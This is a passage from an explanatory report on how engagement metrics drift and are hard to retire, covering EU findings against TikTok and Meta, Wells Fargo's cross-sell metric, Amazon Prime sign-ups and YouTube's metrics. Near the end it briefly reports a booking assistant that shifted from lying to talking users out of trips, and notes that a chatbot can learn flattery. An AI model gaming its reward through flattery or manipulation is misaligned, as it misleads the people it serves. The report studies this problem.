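How much an audit reveals about a metric depends on which tests the auditor runs. Suppose a video app has listed compulsive use as a risk. An auditor who checks only the process would confirm that the company wrote an assessment, consulted experts and assigned someone to address the problem. An auditor who examines the optimisation target would get the ranking weights and past experiment results, then check whether changes that raised watch time also raised use by teenagers after midnight. The rules require sufficient evidence and appropriate methods, which leaves auditors to judge how far to go. Readers therefore need to know which tests were run before treating an audit opinion as evidence about the metric.

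Negreiro and Anaç report civil society groups' complaint that platforms don't always support the methods and claims in their risk assessments, which auditors have to work from, with indicators and data. If an assessment doesn't say how a platform measured compulsive use, an auditor or researcher can't repeat the measurement a year later.

Article 40 could fill some of these gaps. Liesenfeld writes in *The Legal Significance of Independent Research based on Article 40 DSA* that lawmakers hoped independent researchers would use the data to produce evidence on threats to society and democracy. For metric drift, the most useful data would be a platform's archive of experiments and any surveys of the people in them. Researchers could then compare older and newer changes, as described earlier. Data on what users saw and clicked would be less useful, because researchers would still have to infer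 the metric from its effects.

### The Commission's findings of 2026

The European Commission enforces the DSA on very large platforms and can demand internal documents and data. In 2026 it published several preliminary findings on products that compete for attention.

The first, on 6 February, concerned TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) states that TikTok had not properly assessed how these features could harm users, and in particular had disregarded signs of compulsive use, including how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it.

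Both of these signs are forms of engagement. TikTok could measure them without a new survey, because an app's ordinary records show when people open it and for how long. Suppose two 14-year-olds each watch for an hour a day, one after school and the other after midnight. Their total time is the same, but a breakdown by hour would flag the second. How often people open the app is harder to interpret, as are return visits to ChatGPT.

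The Commission wants TikTok to change the app's basic design, for example by phasing out infinite scroll, adding effective screen-time breaks (including at night), and adapting the recommender. It considers the existing time limits too easy to dismiss and says parental controls take time and skill to set up. TikTok told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, that the Commission's findings were "categorically false and entirely meritless" and that it would challenge them by every means available.

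On 10 July the Commission objected to infinite scroll and autoplay on Facebook and Instagram, and found that Meta had not done enough to reduce the risks to users' mental health, including children's, according to Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026). Another finding against TikTok that month concerned its protection of minors.

The finding most relevant to metrics came on 6 November, when the European Commission criticised how TikTok chooses videos for its "For You" feed. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the algorithm recommends, even when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. Officials told Martin that this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based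 recommendations (*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, 2026).

Investigators obtained TikTok's internal documents and data, and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips. A moderator reviewing them one at a time would have had no reason to remove any, but the Commission is concerned that watching hundreds or thousands in a row can harm a vulnerable person.

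According to the Commission, TikTok's attempts to vary the feed were ineffective, refreshing it helped only briefly, and the "not interested" button stopped working after a while. Martin also reports that TikTok had identified some of these risks in its own assessments, but investigators judged its analysis and safeguards inadequate. Checking only whether the assessment listed a risk would therefore have given TikTok credit for risks it had not dealt with. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, notes that the Commission alleges breaches of both Article 34 and Article 35, and that the finding has implications for other very large platforms with similar feeds.

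The Commission wants TikTok to rely less on signals it infers from behaviour, such as watch time, and to recommend videos according to preferences that users have stated themselves. The study by Milli and colleagues gives this idea some support, since a feed based on people's stated wishes was less angry. But the study covered only tweets, and someone who feels low may sincerely ask TikTok for sad videos. In September the Commission also proposed the KIDS Act, which would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when recommending content to children. The word "solely" could leave a large loophole, because a platform might comply by giving survey answers a tiny weight alongside watch time.

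Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026) reports that TikTok rejected the November findings as "fundamentally inaccurate". Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute. The Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them. This is a sensible precaution against Goodhart's law, but it also prevents independent researchers from repeating the tests, though TikTok can examine the evidence and reply. An analysis of videos can show that a feed becomes repetitive, but showing that repetition damages mental health requires evidence about people.

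These findings are all preliminary. The companies can respond in writing, and the Commission must consult an advisory board of national regulators before it can rule that a platform has broken the law. Isola told Stokel-Walker that this process took a year or more in an earlier case. The maximum fine is 6% of annual worldwide turnover, but accounts differ on whose turnover would count. Negreiro and Anaç cite TikTok's, which they put at over €30 billion in 2025, for a maximum of about €1.8 billion. Stokel-Walker cites the turnover of TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, which reportedly hoped for as much as $186 billion that year. A turnover of $186 billion would put the maximum at about $11 billion.

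Enforcement is also slow. The Commission opened its TikTok investigation in February 2024 and took more than two and a half years to reach preliminary findings on the "For You" feed. A platform can change its ranking many times in that period, so a regulator may describe a metric the company no longer uses.

### Internal documents and US courts

Internal documents can reveal what no outside test would. Martin describes an internal TikTok review, first reported by Bloomberg, about a control group of roughly 10% of users. TikTok withheld from these users the design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. One of them was Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. US senators demanded answers from the company in August 2026.

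The review does not show that the missing changes would have prevented his death, but it does show that testing a safeguard with a holdout leaves some users without it. Holdouts can also mislead auditors who use test accounts. If a tenth of an auditor's accounts had landed in the control group, their feeds might have differed from the rest for no visible reason, and the auditor could easily have dismissed the difference as noise.

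Lawsuits can also make internal documents public. In March 2026 a US jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent in designing addictive platforms, and awarded damages of $6 million. TikTok, also a defendant in the California litigation, settled before the trial. Negreiro and Anaç describe the verdict as the first time a US jury had held major social media companies liable on these grounds. They consider the sum insignificant for companies of this size, but think the precedent could influence how platforms design their products. The verdict is weaker evidence of metric drift, because a company can be negligent in choosing a metric that never tracked its users' interests.

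## Why is a metric hard to retire once the business relies on it?

A drifted metric is hard to retire because, by the time a company finds the drift, its targets, forecasts and software may depend on the metric. Yet the company may have chosen it mainly because it was easy to measure, which Cunningham says is common with short-term engagement targets.

### The ties that hold a metric in place

The most obvious reason is that targets and pay are tied to the metric. A team that has promised 5% more comments by December will have little to show for its work if the company stops counting comments in June. Where bonuses depend on the metric, as at Duolingo, staff also lose money.

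Forecasts are harder to escape, because managers usually set them as growth on the previous year. Suppose a bank branch opens 1,000 accounts, but customers need only 800. Next year's plan asks for 10% more. If customers' needs haven't changed, the branch has to increase unneeded accounts from 200 to 300, a rise of 50%. If it stopped selling unneeded accounts, it would have to report a 20% fall in sales. Regional managers at the US bank Wells Fargo complained of this problem, according to the *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which the bank's independent directors commissioned after a scandal over fake accounts.

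Past experiments also make a metric hard to replace, because a new one has no track record. In the earlier example of experiment splitting, analysts needed about 160 experiments to detect that a proxy had turned harmful. A company that finishes 20 suitable experiments a year would take eight years to run that many. It can save time if stored logs let it calculate the new metric for past experiments, but it can't go back and survey the people who took part.

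A replacement metric may also provide much less data for training the models that predict it. If an app has 50 million daily users who each see 100 posts, it records 5 billion examples a day of people engaging with a post or ignoring it. If it instead asks one user in a thousand whether a post was worth seeing, and a tenth of them answer, it gets 5,000. Cunningham adds that predicting engagement is a well-defined problem that engineers have solved successfully before, while judging quality is open-ended and hard to validate. Some engineers also consider judging quality paternalistic. Companies worry about appearing to take sides, and in 2020 Facebook told its News Feed engineers to avoid words such as "trust" and "quality".

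Finally, a company that gives up a metric may lose users to competitors that keep it. OpenAI, for example, set a goal for daily users during its "Code Orange", when it felt most threatened by rivals.

### What companies tell investors

A metric that appears in financial reports is harder to change than one that only staff see. In January 2020, the US Securities and Exchange Commission issued guidance that companies should define such metrics, explain how they calculate them and why they are useful to investors, and describe how managers use them. Under the guidance, a company that changes the calculation should consider disclosing what changed, why, and the effect on current and earlier figures, as far as these are material. It may also need to recalculate the earlier figures so that investors can compare them.

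The guidance doesn't stop a company from dropping a metric, and several have dropped well-known ones. Twitter stopped reporting monthly users in 2019, when the number was falling, and began reporting daily users who could be shown advertisements. Meta stopped reporting separate user numbers for Facebook in 2024 but kept the total for all its apps. Netflix stopped publishing quarterly subscriber numbers in 2025. Its shares had fallen about 9% the day after it announced the plan, although it had also given a weak revenue forecast.

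None of the three gave harm to users as its reason. These cases show only that a company can stop reporting a metric to investors, since it could still keep the metric as an internal target.

### Losses appear before harms

When a company drops a metric, the loss often appears within two weeks in numbers managers already track. The harm from keeping the metric may take years to build up, and experts may disagree about its cause. Much of that harm can also fall on people whose losses don't appear in the company's accounts, such as someone harassed by readers of an inflammatory post.

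Instagram faced this problem in 2019, when it tested hiding the number of likes on other people's posts. The test, called Project Daisy, was meant to make teenagers less anxious about likes and improve the company's reputation. *Case Study on Online Youth Harms*, a Harvard working paper based on the leaked Facebook documents, reports the results.

| Outcome on Instagram | Effect of hiding like counts |
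|---|---|
| Revenue | −1.0% (± 0.9) |
| Clicks on advertisements, over two weeks | −0.9% (± 0.3) |
| Comments | −2.1% (± 0.7) |
| Time spent | −0.29% (± 0.24) |
| How often younger users compared their likes with others' | Score fell from 2.64 to 2.44 |
| How good younger users felt when looking at their feed | 3.52 without the change, 3.51 with it |

The survey scores are from the seventh week. Younger users who had tried the change compared likes less and had a better opinion of the idea, but they felt no better about their feeds. The working paper's summary says the change improved teenagers' wellbeing, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

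The survey could easily have missed a real benefit, though. With about 2,700 younger users in each group, it could reliably detect only changes in the average of about 0.08 points or more, if individual answers had a standard deviation of one point. Suppose hiding likes raised the score by half a point for one teenager in 20 and did nothing for the rest. The average would rise by 0.025 points, and Instagram would have needed to survey more than 25,000 people per group to detect it, whereas it could measure clicks on advertisements without a survey.

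Meta's researchers tentatively recommended launching the change on Instagram but called the decision "a judgment call". They cited enthusiasm from policymakers, journalists and academics. The launch planned for March 2020 did not happen. A later document included the option of blocking the launch for missing commercial targets, including revenue. In May 2021 Instagram released the change as a setting that users had to turn on.

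An optional setting was a reasonable response to mixed evidence, since many people used like counts to find popular posts. But the evidence of lost revenue was not strong either, because the margin of error ran from a 0.1% loss to a 1.9% loss. Managers could convert that range into dollars, but they could not put a dollar figure on teenagers' anxiety.

Facebook faced a similar choice in its "bad for the world" experiment. The New York Times reported in November 2020 that the company had asked users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world, and found that widely seen posts were more likely to be judged bad. Engineers trained a model to predict which posts users would judge bad, and moved those posts down the feed. People saw less objectionable content but opened Facebook less often. The team then tried a version that demoted more posts, but less strongly. It left more objectionable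 posts in people's feeds but didn't reduce how often they opened Facebook, and the company approved it.

Facebook still got some of the benefit, and its survey was not a neutral measure of harm. Cunningham explains that platforms try many wordings and choose partly by how well the answers match the company's own measures of sensitive content, which can produce awkward questions such as "is this good for the world?" Even so, Facebook designed a change to reduce harm and then adjusted its strength until a usage metric stopped falling. Zuckerberg's condition for changing MSI, that the change should not lower MSI much, worked the same way.

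### Wells Fargo's cross-sell metric

Wells Fargo used its "cross-sell metric" both to set sales targets and to impress investors. The metric was the average number of products, such as accounts and cards, per retail household. Wells Fargo published it from at least 2000 until 2016, according to the SEC's *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2020), and presented its growth as proof that the bank was meeting customers' needs.

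By about 2010, many in the bank thought its sales plans were far too high to meet by selling only products that customers wanted. Some employees persuaded customers to open accounts they didn't need, and others opened accounts without permission. The share of new checking and savings accounts that received more than a trivial deposit fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012. This fall is unusually good evidence of drift because deposits gave the bank a sign, separate from its sales figures, of whether customers wanted the accounts. The true decline may have been larger, since some employees moved customers' money between accounts to make new ones look used.

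Pay explains only part of this. In early 2012 a branch banker who made about nine qualifying sales a day could earn a quarterly bonus of $250, and one who made 13 could earn $800. But the directors' lawyers reviewed 1,341 records of employees who had been dismissed or resigned, and found that the employees blamed sales pressure much more often than bonuses. Many feared losing their jobs. Cutting the bonuses while keeping the targets would probably have left much of the problem in place.

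The metric's tie to investors kept the targets high. In October 2012, a risk officer asked why leaders were preparing a plan they knew staff couldn't achieve. The head of deposit products replied that they were "backed up against the wall due to the cross-sell metric". The following year, the bank added active accounts for sending money abroad to the metric without telling investors. These accounts contributed 0.04 of the metric's 0.11 increase that year, and the rest came from products that had been inactive for at least a year.

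In 2015 managers developed an alternative called "active cross-sell", which counted only products that customers had used. They found that up to a tenth of the products in the published figure had been idle for 12 months. They considered giving investors the new figure but never did, partly because it would have prompted questions about past sales.

The size of the correction helps to explain their reluctance. The metric stood at about 6.16 at the end of 2013. The directors' report found that removing all unfunded and potentially unauthorised accounts would have lowered it by at most 0.04 in any quarter, so the suspected fraud had little effect on the published number. But removing a tenth of all products would have cut the metric to about 5.5, a drop equal to more than five years of growth at the 2013 rate.

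Wells Fargo's delay in retiring its sales goals was expensive. After its settlements with regulators revealed the scale of the misconduct in September 2016, three falls in its share price cut its market value by about $7.8 billion. The bank ended product sales goals for branch staff that October, and in 2020 it agreed to pay the SEC $500 million for misleading investors. InvestmentNews' *Ex-Wells Fargo CEO Stumpf to pay $2.5 million in SEC settlement* reports that the former chief executive, John Stumpf, paid a further $2.5 million without admitting or denying wrongdoing.

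### Amazon Prime

A count of subscribers can include people who don't know they have subscribed. Suppose 12,000 people join a paid service through a confusing page, and 2,000 of them thought they were only choosing free delivery. A clearer page would reduce sign-ups to 10,000. In an A/B test, it would appear to perform 17% worse, even though it lost only people who had never meant to join.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, accused Amazon of protecting unwanted Prime sign-ups. The FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023) cites a draft memo from late 2020 in which Amazon designers and researchers described techniques meant to trick users into things like recurring bills. Some employees pressed the executives responsible for Prime to fix the problem. But Popular Science's *Amazon tricked millions into renewing Prime subscriptions, FTC lawsuit claims* quotes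 the FTC's allegation that Amazon's leaders "slowed, avoided, and even undid" changes they knew would reduce unwanted enrolment, because those changes would also hurt profits. The FTC made a similar allegation about changes that would make cancellation simpler.

Fortune (2025) reports that Amazon had argued its designs met or exceeded industry standards and were clear to most customers. Amazon and the FTC could both be partly right, since a page that is clear to most people can still mislead millions if enough people see it. Amazon settled in September 2025, on the fourth day of a jury trial, and California Insider's *Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion to Settle FTC Claims* reports that the company did not admit wrongdoing. It agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. The FTC estimated that unwanted enrolment or obstacles to cancelling had affected 35 million people.

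The settlement also requires a clear button for declining Prime and a cancellation process as simple as signing up. *Amazon clarified Prime subscriptions after US FTC scrutiny, ex-researcher says* (Yuan, 2025) reports testimony that Amazon had already made sign-up clearer because of the investigation. If so, Amazon made the change its employees had asked for only after a regulator investigated. The public evidence does not show whether the subscriber count had drifted or had always included many unwilling members.

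### The case for keeping a metric

Companies have good commercial reasons to defend engagement metrics. Cunningham reports that in experiments, feeds ranked by engagement typically raise long-run daily use by 1% to 9% and time spent by 10% to 99%, compared with chronological feeds. Short tests can understate this advantage, just as they can understate the harm from keeping the metric. In a 2018 Facebook experiment with a mostly chronological feed, time spent was down 3% after ten days and still falling. In the 2020 election experiment described earlier, it fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months.

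Companies do not always put engagement first. Cunningham says content moderation often makes up around 5% of platforms' total costs, even though it typically affects retention by about 0.1% or less. Platforms spend this money partly from a sense of duty and partly to avoid trouble with advertisers, regulators and the press.

A stable metric also keeps teams honest. If a team could reject a metric whenever the results were unwelcome, it could explain away every failed launch as "drift", and managers could choose whichever number favoured their project.

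An alarm about drift may also be wrong. Suppose 5% of a company's metrics drift in a given year, and its annual audit detects 80% of those but also flags 5% of sound metrics. Out of 1,000 metrics, the audit would flag 40 of the 50 that had drifted and about 48 of the 950 that had not. Only 46% of the alarms would be right. If an independent repeat of the audit also flagged a metric, the probability that it had drifted would rise to 93%.

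A company can reasonably wait for the repeat before retiring a metric, but it can suspend the metric in the meantime. Staff would keep recording it to preserve the data, but stop using it to approve launches or train models.

### Who should be able to suspend a metric

Whether suspension is worthwhile depends on whose losses the decision-maker counts. Take an alarm with a 46% chance of being right. If the company gives users' losses the same weight as its own, it should suspend the metric when the harm from continued use would be more than about 1.2 times the benefit it would give up:

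0.54 / 0.46 ≈ 1.2

A manager who gives users' losses a tenth of that weight would wait to retire the metric until the harm was about 12 times the benefit, and one whose bonus depends on the metric might wait even longer. This is a good reason to let someone who does not own the target decide when to retire the metric.

At Wells Fargo, the people responsible for the sales targets also controlled most of the scrutiny of them. The retail division's risk officer reported to its head, Carrie Tolstedt, and had only a weaker reporting line to the bank's central risk staff. The bank's chief risk officer, Michael Loughlin, could raise concerns but could not order the division to change. When a regional leader, Lisa Stevens, discussed sales pressure with him in 2012, Tolstedt told her to stop talking to him. Tolstedt also hesitated to end a January sales campaign that regional leaders blamed for poor-quality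 accounts. One witness said Tolstedt was "scared to death" that ending it could hurt sales for the whole year.

The bank's internal investigators seem to have worked free of pressure from the sales divisions, but their independence was not enough to end the sales goals. In August 2004 they recommended that the bank consider reducing or eliminating the goals. Their report reached the chief auditor, an employment lawyer and others, but the directors found no evidence that anyone passed the recommendation further up, and the goals lasted another 12 years. Auditors checked whether the bank detected violations and dismissed the people responsible. They rated this process effective without asking why so many employees were breaking the rules.

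Loughlin later paid a $1.25 million penalty without admitting or denying a banking regulator's findings. BankersOnline's *Former Wells Fargo risk officer pays $1.25M CMP* notes that his duties included "credible challenge" to business leaders. But he had no authority to suspend the sales targets he was supposed to challenge.

A better arrangement would let a senior person outside the product team suspend a metric for a fixed period, such as 90 days, while staff repeat the test. That person's pay should not depend on the metric. The time limit matters because someone who loses nothing from a suspension may be too quick to order one. The head of the product should be able to appeal to the board rather than the chief executive, who may be just as committed to the metric. John Stumpf, for example, championed cross-selling for years as chief executive of Wells Fargo.

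Whoever has the power to retire a metric also needs direct access to the data. In 2015 the risk committee of Wells Fargo's board asked for the total number of employees dismissed over sales practices. In its presentation that May, management mentioned 230 dismissals but left out the division-wide total. The board learned that the total was about 5,300 only in September 2016, through the settlements with regulators.

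## What can replace a drifted metric, and will the replacement drift too?

A company that suspends a metric still needs a way to choose between versions of its product. It could use ratings of content quality, surveys, long-run retention or users' own settings. Each corrects some fault of clicks and viewing time. But companies often judge a new measure by whether it predicts return visits, so the new metric still serves the old aim. A replacement will probably drift too, although a good one may take longer.

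### Degrees of retirement

A company can retire a metric partly or completely.

| Degree | Example |
|---|---|
| Lower its weight | Facebook's first cuts to the weight of the angry reaction |
| Remove it for some content or users | Facebook's decision in 2021 to give predicted comments and shares no weight for political posts |
| Cap its influence | Limits on how far blocks and reports can push a post down the feed |
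| Monitor it without rewarding it | A team that still records watch time but has no target for it |
| Drop it | Staff stop calculating it |

Cunningham and colleagues say that some platforms cap the influence of blocks and reports because people use them strategically against opponents. A cap can also work when lowering a signal's weight does not. Suppose a like earns a post 1 point and a comment earns it 5. A family photo with 40 likes and 4 comments scores 60, and a quarrel with 10 likes and 60 comments scores 310. Halving the weight on comments still leaves the quarrel ahead, by 160 to 50. If the company caps the points from comments at 25 per post, the photo keeps its 60 points and the quarrel drops to 35.

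Cunningham and colleagues list company-wide goals, team goals, launch decisions and the ranking formula as places where a metric can act as an objective. Removing a drifted metric from only the ranking formula may achieve little, because launch decisions based on it can push the product in the same direction on their own.

### Making the switch

A company can move from one metric to another in four steps:

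1. **Run both metrics side by side.** Calculate both in every experiment for several months, and have people review the cases where they disagree.
2. **Rescore past experiments.** Work out which changes each metric would have launched, and compare those choices with what happened later. Sigerson and colleagues describe this kind of backtesting as a way to compare decision rules without assuming how a metric causes long-run effects.
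3. **Keep a holdout on the old metric.** It should last at least a year.
4. **Fix a review date.** The new metric should lose its role on that date unless someone shows that it still works.

Rescoring may provide less evidence than the size of the archive suggests. If two metrics agree on 180 of 200 past changes, only the other 20 help choose between them. Even if the new metric made the better choice in 14 of those, tossing a coin for each would do at least as well about 6% of the time.

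The holdout needs maintenance too. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, warns that engineers may neglect the models serving held-out users. Those users' feeds would then get worse, making the new system look better than it is. The report recommends an annual independent audit to check for this.

### YouTube's successive metrics

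YouTube once designed its search and suggestion features to generate views. In *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, YouTube acknowledged that this rewarded videos for attracting clicks, even if people then stopped watching. It switched to watch time in 2012, reasoning that people who watched more were happier with what they had found and that more viewing would bring creators more revenue. Some creators were already trying to exploit measures of viewing by shortening videos so that people would finish them or lengthening them to collect more minutes.

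*On YouTube's Recommendation System*, a later account by YouTube, reports that views immediately fell by 20% when the company began optimising for watch time. Cunningham and colleagues note that the company also reported a long-run increase in retention. But watch time included time people regretted, since they sometimes stayed up late watching random videos. YouTube began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counted only time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime". Because few people answer, a model predicts everyone else's ratings.

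YouTube moved towards measuring satisfaction in 2016, according to a spokeswoman cited by Fortune (2019). By 2019 the company was also tracking total time on the site and "quality watch time". It demoted its older metrics, clicks and watch time, but kept them as signals.

YouTube now lists "long-term viewer satisfaction" among its recommendation system's goals. Social Media Today's *YouTube provides new overview of how its video recommendation systems work* quotes an employee saying the company pursues this "so viewers keep coming back". In PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says*, Beaupré, the director, also describes the aim as long-term value, measured by whether people return and feel the platform delivered.

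YouTube's first switch, away from counting views, clearly fixed a fault, since a view counted the same whether someone watched for ten seconds or ten minutes. YouTube's accounts don't show that views had once tracked satisfaction, so the fault may have been there from the start. They also give no figures on whether viewers became more satisfied after either change. Facebook's MSI, which replaced an emphasis on time spent, shows that a new metric can fix one problem and create another.

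### Quality ratings and surveys

A quality rating gives a post the same score no matter who sees it. Platforms get these scores from paid raters, from software trained on the raters' judgements, or from simple rules. Most platforms at a workshop held by Cunningham and colleagues gave quality ratings substantial weight, and participants generally believed that many of these ratings increase long-run retention.

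Approval from people who usually disagree with each other is a promising sign of quality. In 2020 an internal Facebook study found that comments that drew engagement from a politically diverse audience tended to be much better than those that appealed to one side. Such approval is probably harder to exploit than a raw count of likes, because an attack on one party seldom pleases supporters of both.

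Surveys can instead measure what each person thinks of a post. Platforms ask a random sample of users, so the most active people don't dominate the results. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used surveys about individual posts. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by whether users would consider them worth their time, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

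The main weakness of survey-based metrics is that people's answers are hard to predict. One platform reported a typical correlation of only 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so a post predicted to score one standard deviation above average will, on average, score only a fifth of a standard deviation above it. Survey wording also matters because most people choose four or five on a five-point scale. YouTube has therefore offered options running up to "absolutely outstanding" to separate good videos from very good ones.

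Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports better results from asking people how well a video matches their interests. When the company's earlier rules of thumb identified a video as a match, they were right about 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the new model. In an A/B test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.8% and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

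These results are encouraging, but Meta trained the model on the survey it then used to measure improvement. The model's inputs also include the main system's existing predictions, many of which concern engagement. It may therefore repeat some of the mistakes the survey was supposed to correct.

Companies also use behaviour to decide whether to trust a survey. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) treats users' answers as reliable partly because they correlate strongly with behavioural feedback. Some agreement suggests that people aren't answering at random. But a survey adds the most information when it disagrees with behaviour, as when someone watches a video to the end and says it was a waste of time.

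### A survey chosen because it predicts return visits

In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) at Meta explicitly test survey questions by how well the answers predict return visits. They asked people who had just seen a video how likely they were to come back to the platform for more posts like it. They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries and compared this question with two others, which they put to separate samples. For each question, they tested whether adding the answers to a model that already had extensive data on users' behaviour improved its predictions of who would return the next day.

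| Survey answer added to the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 78.0% |
| Likelihood of returning for similar posts | 83.0% |
| Whether the video was worth the person's time | 78.0% |
| How well the video matched the person's interests | 78.2% |

Asking whether a video was worth someone's time may be the best of the three questions for detecting a compulsive product, even though it is useless by this standard. Someone who resents spending an hour on short clips, but expects to do the same tomorrow, could truthfully say that a clip was not worth their time and that they were very likely to return. A ranking based on how likely people say they are to return would promote that clip.

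Bakhshi and colleagues then changed a video feed's ranking to include users' predicted answers about returning. Over 14 days, sessions per user rose by 0.03%, with a margin of error nearly as large. Reports of bad content fell by 1.4% and "not interested" responses by 2.6%, so the change probably removed some videos that people disliked. The researchers acknowledge that their results do not establish any longer-run value to users.

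### Long-run retention and blended metrics

Optimising directly for long-run retention avoids some short-term tricks, but return visits are too rare and delayed to train most models on, so engineers look for earlier signs of retention. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest chose its signs. The researchers studied people who had used the site on no more than one day a week for two weeks, and looked for behaviour that preceded a rise to at least three days a week. About 4% of these users made that change.

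On Pinterest, clicks seemed to be a good sign that someone would become a regular user. But after the researchers adjusted for how many posts people had seen, more clicks went with a lower chance of becoming one. Saving posts and exploring chains of related ones remained good signs, and Pinterest now rewards recommendations that lead to such behaviour.

Part of the justification is that deeper actions are associated with longer sessions, and people return about two hours sooner after a longer session. But people with more free time may both stay longer and return sooner, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is observational. This attempt to look beyond immediate engagement therefore still relies partly on session length, which Kleinberg and colleagues' model showed can rise while users lose out. Wang and colleagues also warn that a fixed proxy can become outdated as users'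 interests change.

Chou proposes a compromise for companies that can measure their main goal, but only with a lot of noise:

blended effect = a × effect on proxy + (1 − a) × effect on main metric

The best value of a, the proxy's weight, falls as experiments get larger, because a large experiment can measure the main metric reliably. Chou estimated the weights for one Netflix programme from 15 past A/B tests, using clicks as the proxy and plays as the main metric. With 5 million people per group, the median size, clicks get 52% of the weight. With 25 million, they get about 10%.

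Suppose a change raises clicks by 2 units and lowers plays by 1:

5 million per group: 0.52 × 2 − 0.48 × 1 = +0.56

25 million per group: 0.10 × 2 − 0.90 × 1 = −0.70

The larger experiment would reject a change that the smaller one favours. If the company used clicks alone, larger experiments would lead it to mistakenly launch more changes that raise clicks without affecting plays, because they are more likely to detect the rise in clicks. In one of Chou's simulated settings, with a correlation of 0.8 between the true effects on the two metrics, a proxy-only rule would launch about 28% of changes that do nothing for the main metric when each group has 1,000 people, and about 45% when each has 20,000.

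Blending therefore offers some protection if clicks stop predicting plays, especially in large experiments. Smaller experiments still depend on weights estimated from past data. Plays are also a form of engagement, so the blend can't show whether plays have stopped tracking users' interests.

### Asking users to choose

Users' settings are a more direct guide to what they want, and ranking by stated preferences made Twitter feeds less angry in the experiment described earlier. But most platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that only a few percent of users use ranking controls, apart from choosing whom to follow. Defaults have far more influence. Only 0.72% of Instagram users hid like counts when they had to opt in, while 35% left them hidden when that was the default.

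Moehring and colleagues therefore want platforms to offer a feed designed for "long-term user value", meaning outcomes that match people's considered preferences, and to make it the default for minors. A platform that doesn't know what minors value in the long term would have to give them a non-personalised feed. They also want platforms to disclose the metrics used to judge product teams. If auditors checked these disclosures, they could find a metric that had been removed from the ranking formula but was still used as a team target.

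The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds Model Bill* (2025) would extend the default to everyone and require audited holdouts lasting at least 12 months. *SB3454*, a bill from the Illinois General Assembly's 2025–2026 session, contains the same requirement for default feeds.

The model bill accepts answers to any survey question a platform asks as evidence of long-term value, though it excludes clicks, likes and viewing time. A company could argue that a feed optimised for people's stated likelihood of returning meets the requirement. Moehring and colleagues also allow platforms to track long-term value through daily active use, though they suggest that outside surveys of regret could check the platforms' claims. Regulators would need to insist on that check, because a compulsive product could otherwise pass.

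### How much a better metric helps

The v and h model can show how long a better metric might last. Suppose a replacement captures all of a change's value to users but only a fraction k of its exploitative pull:

R = v + kh

corr(R, U) = (Var v − k Var h) / √((Var v + k² Var h)(Var v + Var h))

The original metric picked up all of the pull (k = 1), and in the model's later period its correlation with users' interest was −0.6. In the same conditions, a survey that picked up only a tenth of the pull (k = 0.1) would have a correlation of +0.26. Optimising for it would start to favour harmful changes only when the variance of v fell below a tenth of the variance of h.

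However, optimising for the survey may increase k. Creators can learn to end a weak video on a touching moment, and a chatbot can learn to give the kind of praise that people sincerely rate as helpful. If k rose to 0.5, the correlation would fall to −0.32. YouTube sets aside some survey answers to check how well its model predicts ratings, but this doesn't show whether high ratings still reflect value.

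### Rules that no metric can override

A company can also rule out some options regardless of how they affect its metrics. YouTube does this to some extent by demoting "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules. In its account of its recommendation system, YouTube says that someone may be very satisfied with videos claiming the Earth is flat, and that its responsibilities to users and society can overrule signals such as clicks and surveys. After the demotion policy began in 2019, US watch time on borderline videos recommended from channels people didn't subscribe to fell by 70%.

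YouTube uses human evaluators with published guidelines to decide which videos are borderline, and trains software to copy their judgements. It admits that misinformation changes quickly and that people often disagree about what counts. YouTube aims to keep views of borderline videos that come from recommendations below 0.5% of all views, but this metric could also drift if creators learned to evade the software.

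Rules about a product's own conduct are easier to check. If an app must not send notifications to children between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., its logs will show any violation, and nobody has to prove that a particular message did harm. But the rule also blocks useful messages, such as one from a friend who needs help. A narrow rule can also push optimisation towards a similar tactic, much as the booking assistant in Williams and colleagues' experiment stopped lying and began talking users out of their trips. A rule against flattery would be even harder to write, since the same compliment can be honest in one conversation and manipulative in another.

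A chronological feed is a much blunter rule, because it prevents a platform from ranking posts by quality as well as by engagement. In the 2020 election experiment mentioned earlier, chronological feeds increased untrustworthy content by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. Moehring and colleagues add that such feeds reward people for posting constantly.

Rules and metrics can work better together. Suppose that, in the later period of the v and h model, a ban on the worst tricks cuts the variance of h from 1 to 0.1. The original metric's correlation with users' interest then rises from −0.6 to +0.43, even though the team's ideas are no better. The improvement would last until the team, or the creators it depends on, found enough tricks that the ban didn't cover.
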